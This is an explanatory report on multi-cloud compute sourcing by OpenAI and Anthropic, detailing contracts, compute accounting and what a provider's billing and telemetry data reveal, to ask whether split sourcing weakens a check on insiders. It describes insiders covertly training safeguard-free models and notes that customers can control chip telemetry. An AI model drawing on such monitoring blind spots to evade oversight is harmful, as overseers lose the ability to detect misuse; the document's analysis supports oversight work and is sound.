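# Multi-cloud sourcing by frontier AI labs and what any one compute provider can see

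## How frontier labs rent computing power, and the argument about who can see it

Multi-cloud sourcing means buying computing power from several cloud companies at the same time. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both buy this way, though each used to rely mainly on one cloud company. Both are frontier labs, meaning companies that train the most capable AI models. The switch matters commercially, but it also bears on oversight. A cloud company learns something about what its customers do with its machines, and it might learn a good deal about a customer that uses no other supplier. When a customer buys from half a dozen cloud companies, it is less clear that any of them knows how much computing the customer does in total. Whether any of them does, and whether that matters for catching people inside a lab who misuse its most capable systems, depends first on how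 labs get their computing power.

### Compute and how to measure it

"Compute" is short for computing power. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, uses the term for specialized chips together with the software and infrastructure they need to run. The word can also mean the chips alone, or the number of calculations a processor performs per second. In practice, people measure a lab's compute by counting its chips, adding up the electrical power its machines can draw, or counting operations, which are single calculations such as a multiplication.

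Chips differ in speed, so a plain count misleads. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the inputs to AI development, gets around this by converting every chip into a number of H100s, an AI chip made by Nvidia. The yardstick in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) is the H100's on-paper speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second, for calculations on small (8-bit) numbers. From there it is easy to get to operations. Take 100,000 H100s and run them for 90 days:

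100,000 chips × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second × 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations

A real job gets less out of the same chips because they spend part of their time waiting for data. The hundred thousand chips are also a measure of capacity, which a lab can leave idle, while the 10²⁷ operations are a measure of use.

### Why frontier models need so much of it

An AI model consists largely of numbers called weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. To train one, a developer feeds it billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights as the model makes mistakes. The first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Post-training then refines the model for particular uses and needs less computing power. Any computation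 that produces or improves a model in this way is called a training run. Labs keep making their runs larger because larger runs have consistently produced better models. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all.

Inference is running a finished model, whether to answer a customer or to do a task for the lab's own researchers on an unreleased model. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute that training took, but popular models answer hundreds of millions of people. Newer "reasoning" models also use more compute per answer because they work through long chains of intermediate steps before they reply. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that most of Anthropic's spending on compute in 2025 went to research and training.

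OpenAI has disclosed the electrical capacity of the data centers it rents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) lists it as 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. One gigawatt would power roughly a million American homes. The 2025 capacity is equivalent to about 1.7 million H100 chips, though the conversion depends on which generations of chip OpenAI rents, and Epoch AI's 90% range is 1.25 to 2.19 million. The nearest equivalent figure for Anthropic, 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, comes from a memo OpenAI wrote for its investors, so it is a competitor's estimate. Some forecasters expected each lab to have 5 or 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026.

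Compute is also the labs' largest expense. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on it in the second quarter of 2026, against revenue of $11.6 billion, according to its IPO prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

### From chip to provider

The smallest relevant unit of computing power is the accelerator, a chip built for AI work. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), but Google has its tensor processing units (TPUs) and Amazon has Trainium. According to USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a guide from an advisory commission of the US Congress, an accelerator needs a host server with ordinary processors, memory and storage, which is why vendors sell accelerators already mounted in server racks. A cluster is many racks wired together with a fast network so that thousands of chips can work on one job. A data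 center is the facility that houses clusters and provides their power and cooling. The largest known AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, holds the equivalent of 1.5 million Nvidia H100s by Epoch AI's estimate.

A compute provider is a company that owns or operates data centers and rents their computing power to others. The term comes from *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), which uses it because "cloud" describes a business model more than an activity. In the paper, a provider is the legal entity that runs the machines, wherever they are, so one provider may serve the same lab from several sites. The definition excludes services that only offer access to a ready-made model, such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI runs on rented machines. The largest providers, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers. Newer and smaller companies that rent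 out mostly AI chips, such as CoreWeave, are called neoclouds.

An Amazon campus in Indiana, part of Project Rainier, has all the layers in one place. Amazon designed the accelerators and supplies the data centers, which held about 700,000 Trainium chips at the end of 2025. Epoch AI judges that Anthropic is the only customer there, or close to it. Amazon bills Anthropic, whose engineers decide what the chips compute.

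Heim and colleagues say labs rent computing power because of upfront costs and economies of scale. A provider that already runs dozens of sites can find land, power and cooling more cheaply than a young company can, and it can spread the expense over many customers. Speed probably matters as much, since renting machines that someone else has already started to build shortens the wait. A gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI, and OpenAI's capacity tripled in each of the two years to the end of 2025. At that pace, a site large enough for all of a lab's work when construction began would cover about a tenth of it when the site opened.

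OpenAI and Anthropic are the two large labs that depend on other companies' machines. Epoch AI found that their cloud partners own virtually all of the compute the two labs use. Google and Meta mostly own the chips that their AI divisions use, and SpaceX built data centers for its own AI work before it began renting some of them to Anthropic. The question of what a provider can see is therefore mostly about OpenAI and Anthropic.

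### The worry about insiders

A frontier lab usually has finished or nearly finished models that it has not released but that its staff can use. An insider, meaning one person or a small group at the lab, could use such a model for private ends, perhaps to break into other companies' computers. The insider could also take a large block of the chips the lab rents and train a private version of the model with its safeguards removed. The public would have no way to know, because outsiders understand very little about how AI companies use their systems internally, a gap that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes. Colleagues might notice, unless the insider were senior enough to control what they see. But another company owns the machines and keeps its own records of them, and its employees do not answer to the lab's executives. If that company saw a great deal of computing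 that the lab's known business could not explain, it might ask questions.

### The argument in five premises

In 2024, Heim and colleagues proposed using compute providers to monitor AI companies as a way to enforce rules on them. They compared providers to banks, which keep records and verify identities under anti-money-laundering rules. They argued that providers could tell what type of work a customer is running, such as large-scale training or inference, and how much compute it has used. Providers mostly have the necessary information already, they argued, and would not need to read the customer's code or data. Forlini reported that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which both supply it and compete with it, may "gain insight" into its business and compute requirements.

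Heim and colleagues had in mind a company that breaks a government's rules. Applied to people who misuse a lab from within, and to labs that now have many suppliers, the idea becomes an argument that something has been lost:

1. A provider that supplies all of a lab's compute can see the lab's overall use.
2. Labs now split their purchases among many providers.
3. Each provider sees only its own part.
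4. Nobody puts the parts together.
5. The overall figure is what would reveal misuse by insiders.

Conclusion: splitting purchases among providers removes a check on insiders.

Suppose a lab rents from n providers, and let c₁, c₂, …, cₙ be the compute it uses at each of them over some period. Its total use is C = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ. With a single provider, C equals c₁, so a provider that can measure what its own machines do knows the total. With several, each provider knows only its own term (premise 3), and no regulator, auditor or outside analyst has the whole list either (premise 4).

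Each premise can fail separately, and the conclusion fares differently depending on which one does.

Premise 1 is about the earlier arrangement, when one company supplied nearly everything. It would be false if that company knew how many chips the lab rented but little about how heavily the lab used them. Splitting the purchases would then have caused no loss of visibility, since nobody had the full view before. The discussion of what a single provider can observe about a customer's work is relevant here.

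Premise 2 is about contracts, so the history of how OpenAI and Anthropic came to buy from many providers settles whether it is true. Counting the contracts is not enough, because a lab might have agreements with eight companies and still run most of its work with one, which would still see almost as much as before.

Premise 3 could fail even if no provider saw a rival's records. A lab doesn't have to divide its work evenly, and if it places an entire training run with one provider, that provider sees all of what may be the lab's most important work. The provider might also work out the rest of the lab's compute from its own share and from published deals. Two later discussions cover which work runs where, including whether one training run can span providers, and what a provider can infer about overall use from a partial view.

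Premise 4 fails if anyone adds up a lab's compute across providers. Providers could pool their records, or a government could require them to hand the records over. An analyst might also estimate the total closely enough from disclosed power figures and reported spending, which is how Epoch AI made its estimates. The discussions of combining providers' records and of other ways to learn a lab's total compute cover these possibilities.

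Premise 5 is the only one about insiders. It would fail if the feared misuse took too little compute to change the total, or if it stood out within one provider's share. The total might then be hidden from every provider without making any insider harder to catch. The argument also needs an assumption missing from the five premises, that a provider that noticed something odd would have had the right and the inclination to act. Both this assumption and premise 5 belong to the discussion of whether buying from many providers weakens a check on insiders.

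## How OpenAI and Anthropic came to buy from many providers

The contracts confirm premise 2, that labs now split their purchases among many providers, for both OpenAI and Anthropic. A contract tied OpenAI to Microsoft for more than five years, and OpenAI got out of it in stages. Anthropic doesn't seem to have made a similar promise to any cloud company. It called Amazon its main supplier but also used Google's chips. The idea of a single provider supplying everything therefore fits OpenAI's past much better than Anthropic's.

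### Four kinds of supply relation

Under an exclusive agreement, a lab gets all its compute from one provider. If the provider runs short, the lab has to wait, or the provider has to find machines for it elsewhere.

A right of first refusal is looser than exclusivity. The lab must offer each new piece of business to the holder of the right first, and it can sign with another provider only if the holder declines. A holder that declines may still know about the work, because it can hardly decide whether to supply the capacity without knowing how much the lab wants and when.

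Calling a provider a "primary" partner ranks it first but doesn't by itself stop a lab from buying from others. In October 2025, Anthropic called Amazon its "primary training partner and cloud provider" in the same announcement that said it would use up to a million of Google's chips. OpenAI (2026) described Microsoft as its "primary cloud partner" and attached only one duty to that description, which is that OpenAI's products ship first on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, unless Microsoft can't and chooses not to support them. Neither lab said what share of its compute comes from its primary partner.

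Under a non-exclusive agreement, a lab must buy what it has contracted for but can buy additional compute from any provider. The agreement does not require the lab to tell the provider about its other suppliers. Amazon and Microsoft are both primary partners, and both now have non-exclusive agreements.

### Microsoft's two exclusivities

Microsoft once restricted both where OpenAI could get its computing power and who could offer OpenAI's models to customers. Press reports often confuse these two restrictions. Most business customers reach the models through an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send requests to a model and receive answers. For years, Microsoft's Azure was the only cloud that could host OpenAI's API. Microsoft also had an exclusive license to use OpenAI's technology in its own products.

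OpenAI (2019) announced that Microsoft would become its "exclusive cloud provider" but only its "preferred partner" for commercializing its technology. Microsoft's exclusive right to supply OpenAI with cloud computing was replaced by a right of first refusal in January 2025, which lapsed in October 2025. Microsoft kept its hold on sales of OpenAI's technology until April 27, 2026.

By that last date, OpenAI had been signing deals with other providers for over a year. The April amendment gave it the freedom to sell all its products through them. Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026) said the new terms would let OpenAI "go beyond Microsoft's Azure", and a reader could easily conclude that OpenAI had rented all its machines from Microsoft until then. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, wrote more carefully that the amendment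 seemed to give Microsoft's blessing to what was already happening.

Microsoft's sales exclusivity also gave it some of OpenAI's computing work, because a company that hosts an API also runs the machines that answer the requests. Microsoft (2025) stated in January of that year that OpenAI's API was exclusive to Azure and ran on Azure. So even after OpenAI could rent machines elsewhere, one category of its inference had to stay with Microsoft. In February 2026, a joint statement by Microsoft and OpenAI narrowed that category to "stateless" calls, in which the model answers each request without memory of earlier ones. Stateless calls sold through a partnership between OpenAI and Amazon would still run on Microsoft's machines. Until April 2026, the sales exclusivity therefore guaranteed Microsoft a complete view of this part of OpenAI's work.

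### OpenAI leaves Microsoft in stages

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. OpenAI agreed to move its services to Azure, and the companies planned to build new supercomputing technology there together (Microsoft, 2019). Microsoft described the exclusivity most explicitly in January 2023, when it announced a further multibillion-dollar investment and wrote that Azure would power "all OpenAI workloads across research, products and API services" (Microsoft, 2023). Microsoft in these years was the provider most likely to have had a full view of a frontier lab's computing.

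In June 2024, before the exclusivity ended, Oracle (2024) announced that it would provide extra capacity for OpenAI by extending the Azure platform onto Oracle's own cloud. OpenAI then clarified that its relationship with Microsoft had not changed and that it would still pre-train its frontier models on the supercomputers it had built with Microsoft, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds AI capacity in the Oracle cloud*. Heim and colleagues define a provider by who runs the machines, so by their definition OpenAI already had a second provider. Microsoft presumably still knew how much capacity Oracle was supplying, since it reached OpenAI through Azure.

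On January 21, 2025, Microsoft gave up exclusivity on new capacity in exchange for a right of first refusal, and it approved OpenAI's plans to build additional capacity, mainly for research and training. OpenAI also made what Microsoft described only as a new, large commitment to Azure. The same month, OpenAI announced Stargate, a plan with Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank to spend $500 billion on 10 gigawatts of data centers.

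CoreWeave signed first, in March 2025, with a five-year OpenAI contract worth up to $11.9 billion. Expansions worth up to $4 billion in May and up to $6.5 billion in September brought the total to about $22.4 billion, according to CoreWeave (2025). Microsoft, OpenAI's existing partner, had been CoreWeave's largest customer, with about 62% of its revenue in 2024, according to Reuters' *CoreWeave to offer compute capacity in Google's new cloud deal with OpenAI* (2025).

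OpenAI next turned to Google, although the two compete in search and chatbots. They concluded the deal in May 2025 after months of discussions, and by July OpenAI had publicly listed Google Cloud as a supplier alongside Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI adds Google Cloud as supplier to meet AI compute demands* (2025). OpenAI's ties to Microsoft had held up an earlier agreement, according to BusinessWorld's *OpenAI to tap Google in unprecedented cloud service deal despite AI rivalry*. Neither company disclosed the price. Reuters' sources said that Google would get some of the computing capacity from CoreWeave and resell it to OpenAI.

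The Oracle deal of July 2025 was much larger than either. OpenAI (2025) described it as up to 4.5 gigawatts of additional capacity, worth more than $300 billion over five years. *OpenAI Turns to Oracle for Compute* cites an earlier *Wall Street Journal* figure of $30 billion a year, half the yearly average that OpenAI's numbers imply. In September OpenAI named sites for the expansion in Texas, New Mexico and the Midwest. It also announced two sites with SoftBank, in Ohio and Texas, that could reach 1.5 gigawatts within 18 months. The Oracle agreement alone was for more than twice the 1.9 gigawatts that OpenAI rented from all its providers at the end of 2025.

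Microsoft's right of first refusal was in force while OpenAI signed all of these contracts. If it worked the way such rights normally do, Microsoft had the chance to supply each block of capacity and declined at least part of it. Microsoft did not publish how much OpenAI had to disclose when it offered Microsoft a contract. Still, for nine months after the exclusivity ended, Microsoft could probably have kept a rough tally of the capacity OpenAI was ordering elsewhere. It would have learned much less about how OpenAI used the machines.

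Microsoft's right of first refusal on OpenAI's new infrastructure projects ended on October 28, 2025, when OpenAI reorganized as a public benefit corporation and the two companies rewrote their agreement. In the new agreement, OpenAI committed to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services (OpenAI, 2025). GeekWire's *Microsoft secures 27% stake in OpenAI in new deal* called giving up the right a significant concession in return for a guaranteed sale. Microsoft kept its exclusive license and Azure's exclusivity on the API until an independent panel confirmed that OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence. When the agreement was rewritten, OpenAI had already committed to $1.4 trillion of infrastructure, according to Axios' *What to know about OpenAI's new deal with Microsoft* (2025), and a duty to offer Microsoft every new project first would have been awkward for both companies.

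Six days later, OpenAI announced a seven-year, $38 billion contract with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division (OpenAI, 2025). The contract covered access to hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips, with all the capacity due before the end of 2026. In February 2026, Amazon announced that the companies would add $100 billion to the contract over eight years. OpenAI would use about 2 gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's Trainium chips, and Amazon would invest $50 billion in OpenAI, $35 billion of it later and subject to conditions.

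The amendment of April 27, 2026, removed most of Microsoft's remaining privileges. Microsoft's license to OpenAI's technology runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can serve all its products on any cloud. Microsoft still collects a capped share of OpenAI's revenue through 2030. According to the February statement, this sharing had always covered OpenAI's partnerships with other cloud companies, so Microsoft may still learn something about sales made elsewhere. However, sales are a poor measure of how much computing OpenAI uses, because its internal research generates no sales.

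OpenAI has kept adding providers. In November 2026, TensorWave, a neocloud that uses only AMD chips, agreed to supply it with 457 megawatts of capacity for six years (Dina, 2026, *TensorWave will supply OpenAI with 457MW of AMD-powered AI capacity*). OpenAI will be the only tenant using that capacity. The contract is part of a wider partnership between OpenAI and AMD. TensorWave is the first neocloud the two companies have publicly named as a provider under that partnership, so others may follow.

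| Date | Provider | What was agreed | Capacity | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Microsoft | Exclusive supply; Microsoft invests $1 billion | Not given | OpenAI |
| January 2023 | Microsoft | Exclusive supply of "all" workloads; further investment | Not given | Microsoft |
| June 2024 | Oracle, through Azure | Extra capacity within Microsoft's platform | Not given | Oracle |
| January 2025 | Microsoft | Right of first refusal; large Azure commitment, sum not given | Not given | Microsoft |
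| March to September 2025 | CoreWeave | Three contracts, up to $22.4 billion in all | Not given | CoreWeave |
| May 2025 | Google Cloud | Sum not given; part of the capacity from CoreWeave | Not given | Cyprus Mail, Reuters |
| July 2025 | Oracle | More than $300 billion over five years | Up to 4.5 GW | OpenAI |
| September 2025 | SoftBank | Two sites, sum not given | 1.5 GW within 18 months | OpenAI |
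| October 2025 | Microsoft | A further $250 billion; right of first refusal dropped | Not given | OpenAI |
| November 2025 | AWS | $38 billion over seven years | Hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips | OpenAI |
| February 2026 | AWS | A further $100 billion over eight years | About 2 GW of Trainium | Amazon |
| April 2026 | Microsoft | "Primary" partner; license becomes non-exclusive | No new capacity | OpenAI |
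| November 2026 | TensorWave | Six years, sum not given | 457 MW | Dina |

### Anthropic had two suppliers early on

Anthropic's history has no equivalent of the 2023 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI. Amazon was the largest, or nearly the largest, of its cloud-company backers in the early years. Amazon invested $8.0 billion in Anthropic from 2023 to 2025, according to an Amazon quarterly report cited by capefearadvisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Amazon also built Project Rainier, where Anthropic is the main or only customer. But when Anthropic expanded its use of Google's TPUs in October 2025, Google Cloud head Thomas Kurian said that Anthropic's teams had been getting good results from the chips "for several years". Amazon may have seen most of Anthropic's computing before 2025, but it probably never saw all of it.

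The October 2025 agreement with Google gave Anthropic access to up to one million TPUs. Anthropic described it as worth tens of billions of dollars and expected it to bring well over a gigawatt of capacity online in 2026. On November 18, Anthropic committed to spend $30 billion on Azure and Microsoft promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The deal made Microsoft a major supplier to both labs within a month of giving up its last claim to OpenAI's new business.

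Two larger agreements came in April 2026. On April 6, Anthropic (2026) announced "multiple gigawatts" of TPU capacity, starting in 2027, from Google and Broadcom, a chip company. InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* puts this at about 3.5 gigawatts, while Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* puts it at 5. The deal with Amazon followed on April 20, and both sources put it at up to 5 gigawatts. InterCapital also reports a commitment of more than $100 billion over ten years.

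Anthropic's amended prospectus of November 2, 2026, gives firmer figures, listing the minimum it must pay each of the three big clouds (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion between April 2026 and July 2033, under an agreement signed in March and amended several times since. It must pay Amazon at least $110.0 billion by April 2036, which fits the earlier reports. The minimum for Microsoft is $44.9 billion, about 50% more than the $30 billion announced a year before. Anthropic also expects to spend $125 billion to $150 billion on more TPU capacity between 2028 and 2031, which is not included in its table of obligations.

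In May 2026, Anthropic also began renting capacity at SpaceX's Colossus data centers. The first agreement covered more than 300 megawatts at Colossus 1, and an extension soon added capacity at Colossus 2. Verdict's *Anthropic secures SpaceX deal*, citing SpaceX's prospectus, reported a price of $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with lower payments in the first two months. That comes to a little under $45 billion. By October, after more contracts, Anthropic had access to up to $120.5 billion of SpaceX's compute through 2029, according to Forlini, who cited Anthropic's prospectus.

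Some of the smaller deals would have been large a few years ago. According to capefearadvisors, CoreWeave announced a multi-year contract reportedly worth $6.8 billion, and TeraWulf, a data center company, has leased Anthropic about 401 megawatts at a campus in Kentucky for twenty years, with delivery in 2027 and 2028. Forkast reports a six-year, $10 billion agreement with Volta Infra for 133 megawatts in Norway.

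Anthropic is also starting to set up its own data centers, under the name Anthropic Direct. Forlini reports that partners will find the land and power, run the buildings, and lease the compute to Anthropic. The rent comes to $125.2 billion over five years, more than Anthropic's minimum payments to Google. Anthropic told investors that it expects this part of its supply to grow. If it does, a rising share of Anthropic's work will run on machines that the big clouds don't operate.

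| Date | Provider | What was agreed | Capacity | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Google | Tens of billions of dollars | Up to one million TPUs; well over 1 GW in 2026 | Anthropic |
| November 2025 | Microsoft | $30 billion announced; minimum now $44.9 billion, November 2026 to June 2033 | Not given | AllMind, Sean |
| March 2026, amended to October | Google | Minimum of $121.3 billion, April 2026 to July 2033 | Not given | Sean |
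| April 2026 | Google and Broadcom | Sum not announced | "Multiple gigawatts" from 2027; outside reports have 3.5 or 5 GW | Anthropic, InterCapital, Futurum Group |
| April 2026 | Amazon | Minimum of $110.0 billion, May 2026 to April 2036 | Up to 5 GW | Sean, InterCapital |
| May to October 2026 | SpaceX | First deal $1.25 billion a month to May 2029; all deals up to $120.5 billion | More than 300 MW at Colossus 1, plus Colossus 2 | Verdict, Forlini |
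| Reported in 2026 | CoreWeave | $6.8 billion over several years | Not given | capefearadvisors |
| Reported in 2026 | TeraWulf | Twenty-year lease | About 401 MW, 2027 and 2028 | capefearadvisors |
| Reported in 2026 | Volta Infra | $10 billion over six years | 133 MW | Forkast |

### How real the split is

Judging by contract values, neither lab seems to give nearly all its work to one provider any more. Since January 2025, OpenAI has made deals of stated value with Oracle, Microsoft, AWS and CoreWeave. The largest, with Oracle, accounts for only a little over two-fifths of the total.

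Being the "primary" partner doesn't seem to mean getting the most money either. Amazon held that title at Anthropic in April 2026, but Anthropic's minimum payments to Google are larger and due over a shorter period. Sean calculates them at about $16.5 billion a year for Google and $11.0 billion for Amazon. SpaceX, which has no such title, could receive more than both. Anthropic would pay it an average of over $30 billion a year if it used everything on offer through 2029, though that figure is a maximum and the other two are minimums. OpenAI's contract with Oracle is also bigger than its latest commitment to Microsoft, its primary partner.

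However, much of the contracted capacity in the two tables does not exist yet. TensorWave expects to switch on its first machines for OpenAI in the first half of 2027 and to finish by early 2028. Google and Broadcom start delivering Anthropic's new TPUs in 2027. Anthropic's minimum payments to Microsoft began only in November 2026. Each lab's computing may therefore be more concentrated today than its list of suppliers suggests, and it will spread across more of them as the new capacity comes online.

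Anthropic must pay the three clouds its committed minimums whether or not it uses the capacity. The agreements with Google and Amazon enforce this with a "true-up", which requires Anthropic to pay the difference if it spends less than the minimum. A provider's revenue from Anthropic could therefore hold steady while the chips sat idle. But a lab that has to pay for machines anyway has a strong reason to use them, so these contracts make it more likely that the lab really does divide its work among the providers.

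Resale makes providers harder to count. CoreWeave rents machines to OpenAI directly and to Google for OpenAI's use, so it can hold two parts of OpenAI's computing under two different customers' accounts. Microsoft also rents some of its chips from third parties. In other cases, the owner of the chips doesn't run them. capefearadvisors describes a financing vehicle, with about $35 billion of debt, that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. A lender to such a vehicle knows what the chips cost and whether the rent is paid, but has no reason to know how heavily the chips are used.

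### Why the labs spread their purchases

The best-supported reason is a shortage of computing power. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained publicly about it in October 2024, three months before Microsoft loosened its terms. Microsoft may not have wanted to meet all of OpenAI's demand. Reuters reported in June 2025 that Microsoft was rethinking its data center strategy and had withdrawn from some leases. Anthropic's shortage came later and more suddenly. Its annualized revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion by early April 2026. A company that short of computing power will rent from almost anyone with working machines, even a competitor. In May, Tom Brown, a co-founder who runs Anthropic's compute, explained the Colossus rental by saying that the company would "need to move a lot of atoms" to keep up, as quoted by Techopedia.

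Nearly every announcement mentions price. OpenAI cited the price, performance, scale and security of AWS in November 2025, and Amazon said in February 2026 that Trainium would lower the cost of running OpenAI's models. Such claims are partly advertising. Anthropic has a more specific price argument because it uses several kinds of chip and can run each workload on the one best suited to it. Forlini reports that Anthropic spent years building software that assigns jobs to chips and clouds. Once that software works, adding another provider costs much less than it would for a lab whose programs run on only one kind of chip.

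Anthropic also cites resilience, arguing that customers who depend on Claude are better served if it can run on several platforms. OpenAI has stressed this less in its announcements.

Independence from suppliers matters more than the press releases suggest. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could put their own need for compute ahead of Anthropic's. The evidence for OpenAI is indirect. BusinessWorld described the Google deal as one of several moves to reduce dependence on Microsoft, and an analyst whom Foley quotes saw the April 2026 amendment as part of a general shift to several vendors to avoid lock-in. The October 2025 deal shows the value of independence, since OpenAI guaranteed Microsoft $250 billion of business in return for the freedom to choose its providers.

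The labs have two further motives, raising money and making sales, that they don't present as reasons for diversifying. Amazon's promised investment in OpenAI equals half of what OpenAI agreed to add to its AWS contract, and Amazon and Microsoft both announced investments in Anthropic along with its purchases from them. A lab that needs both capital and chips can get them from the same company, and it can do this with several suppliers. Using several clouds also helps the labs sell their products. OpenAI's Trainium capacity is partly for products that it will offer to Amazon's customers, and Anthropic advertises that Claude is available on all three of the largest clouds.

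No available source shows that either lab spread its purchases to avoid being observed. The closest evidence is the warning in Anthropic's prospectus that its suppliers might gain insight into its business, and that this knowledge "could inform their competitive strategies". That concern is about rivals, not regulators or misuse by the lab's own staff. Anthropic Direct might well ease it, but Forlini describes the project's aims as reducing dependence on competitors and lowering long-run costs.

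A company that wanted to hide its compute use would be unlikely to say so, so the lack of a statement proves little. The labs' public disclosures are better evidence. OpenAI publishes a list of its cloud suppliers, and both labs announce their largest contracts in press releases, often including the sums. Ordinary commercial reasons are also enough to explain every deal in the tables.

Each provider sees only part of a lab's compute use, whatever the lab's motive for using several. The motive matters more if someone tries to total that use across providers. A lab that went to many providers for chips and lower prices has no obvious reason to object if an independent auditor does this. Anthropic's warning suggests that it would object if Amazon or Google did.

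## What a single provider can observe about a customer's work

According to premise 1, a provider that supplies all of a lab's compute can see the lab's overall use. The closest real example is Microsoft, which was OpenAI's only provider until Oracle added capacity in June 2024. Even a sole provider may know how many chips a customer rents, and how heavily it uses them, without knowing whether the customer is training a model or answering users. If the provider does know that, it still may not know what the work is for.

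### Five layers of data

Heim and colleagues sorted the data a provider could hold about a customer into five layers, from the customer's name down to its code. They drew on the privacy policies of six providers, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and on conversations with cloud companies.

| Layer | Examples | Do providers collect it? | What it reveals | Can the customer alter it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
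| Customer identity | Names, billing addresses, payment details, IP addresses, login times | Yes | Who is renting | Yes, much of it |
| Billing records | Hardware requested, hours of use | Yes | How much compute the customer could have used | Hardly or not at all |
| Cluster telemetry | Power draw, network traffic between machines | Yes | Roughly how busy the machines are, and with what kind of work | Only by changing the work itself, probably at a cost in speed |
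| Chip-level telemetry | How busy each chip's cores and memory are | Some do | How much compute the customer did use, and for what kind of work | As for cluster telemetry |
| Code and data | Programs, training data, settings | No | What the work actually is | Providers normally can't inspect it |

The identity layer is mainly useful against strangers who rent machines under a false name. Microsoft, for example, knew who OpenAI was without an identity check. For concerns about insiders, it would be more useful to know which person at the lab started a job. Providers keep names, email addresses and login locations for people in a customer's organization. But a lab that schedules its own jobs on machines it has rented for years decides internally which researcher gets which chips, so the provider would probably see only the lab's account.

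Billing records are the provider's most reliable source of information because it creates them itself and needs them to get paid, but they measure use imprecisely. A provider charges for on-demand machines by the second or hour, so those bills follow use fairly closely, while it charges for reserved machines by the day or month. Frontier labs mostly sign long contracts, so their bills hardly change when machines stand idle.

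Providers collect cluster telemetry to keep their equipment working. They own the power meters and network switches, so they can collect this data without the customer's help.

Chip-level telemetry is more detailed but less complete. Accelerators have built-in counters that record, for example, how many instructions they have executed, but software on the machine has to read them. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, see this as the main weakness of such data, since whoever controls the software also controls the readings. On a rented machine, the customer may well control that software.

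Even accurate records can contain little information about a customer's work. *OmniPilot* (2026) describes an attempt to use a shared computing cluster's job history to find out how fast different AI models ran on it. The database covered every user and 500,000 jobs. It recorded how busy the machines were and how each job ended, but not which model a job ran, how fast the model produced text or what number format it used. Only 903 jobs were recognizable as serving a language model to users. The researchers could have found out more by opening the users' job scripts, but chose not to for privacy reasons.

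A commercial provider is in much the same position with the fifth layer. It stores the customer's code and data on its own disks but has promised not to look at them. According to Heim and colleagues, providers make exceptions when the customer gives permission, when they need access to keep the cluster running, or when the law requires it.

### Compute accounting

Compute accounting means estimating how many operations a customer has used. The simpler of the two methods starts from what the provider has allocated:

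operations ≈ chips × peak speed per chip × time × utilization

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that the work actually achieves. Heim and colleagues give an example with 60,000 H100 chips, 90 days and a utilization of 34%. An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so:

60,000 chips × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second × 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds × 0.34 ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations

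They meant this as the size of cluster a customer would need to reach 10²⁶ operations, the point at which a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report a training run. On these numbers a smaller cluster would do:

10²⁶ ÷ (9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶ × 0.34) ≈ 38,000 chips

The figure of 60,000 would be about right at a utilization of 22%. The gap shows how imprecise the method is, because a provider working from its bills has to guess both the utilization and the number format. If the customer trained with 8-bit numbers, the H100's peak speed doubles, and so does the estimate.

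The provider can still use the bills to calculate an upper limit on the computation the customer did on these chips. At 100% utilization, which nobody achieves, the 60,000 chips could have carried out 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations on 16-bit numbers in the 90 days. Heim and colleagues call this limit the customer's compute budget. For a lab on long contracts, the budget changes only when new machines arrive, so an unapproved job on chips the lab already rented would not change it.

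The second method measures utilization instead of assuming it. The provider reads each chip's utilization at short intervals, multiplies each reading by the chip's peak speed and the length of the interval, and adds up the results. Suppose the 60,000 chips ran at 34% for 60 days and then sat idle for 30. The first method, which assumes 34% throughout, would still give 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, while the second would give about 1.0 × 10²⁶.

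If the provider can't take readings from the chips, it can measure power and network traffic instead. A working accelerator draws far more power than an idle one, but power doesn't rise in proportion to the number of operations, so the provider would first have to calibrate its readings for each type of chip. The measurements also give only an upper limit on the compute used for a job, since some of a chip's operations may be unrelated to it. Heim and colleagues recommend combining several kinds of measurement and judge compute accounting feasible for large training and inference jobs.

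### Workload classification

A provider cannot tell from a total what kind of work a customer is doing. Workload classification means identifying the kind of work without reading the customer's code or data. The most important distinction here is between training and inference.

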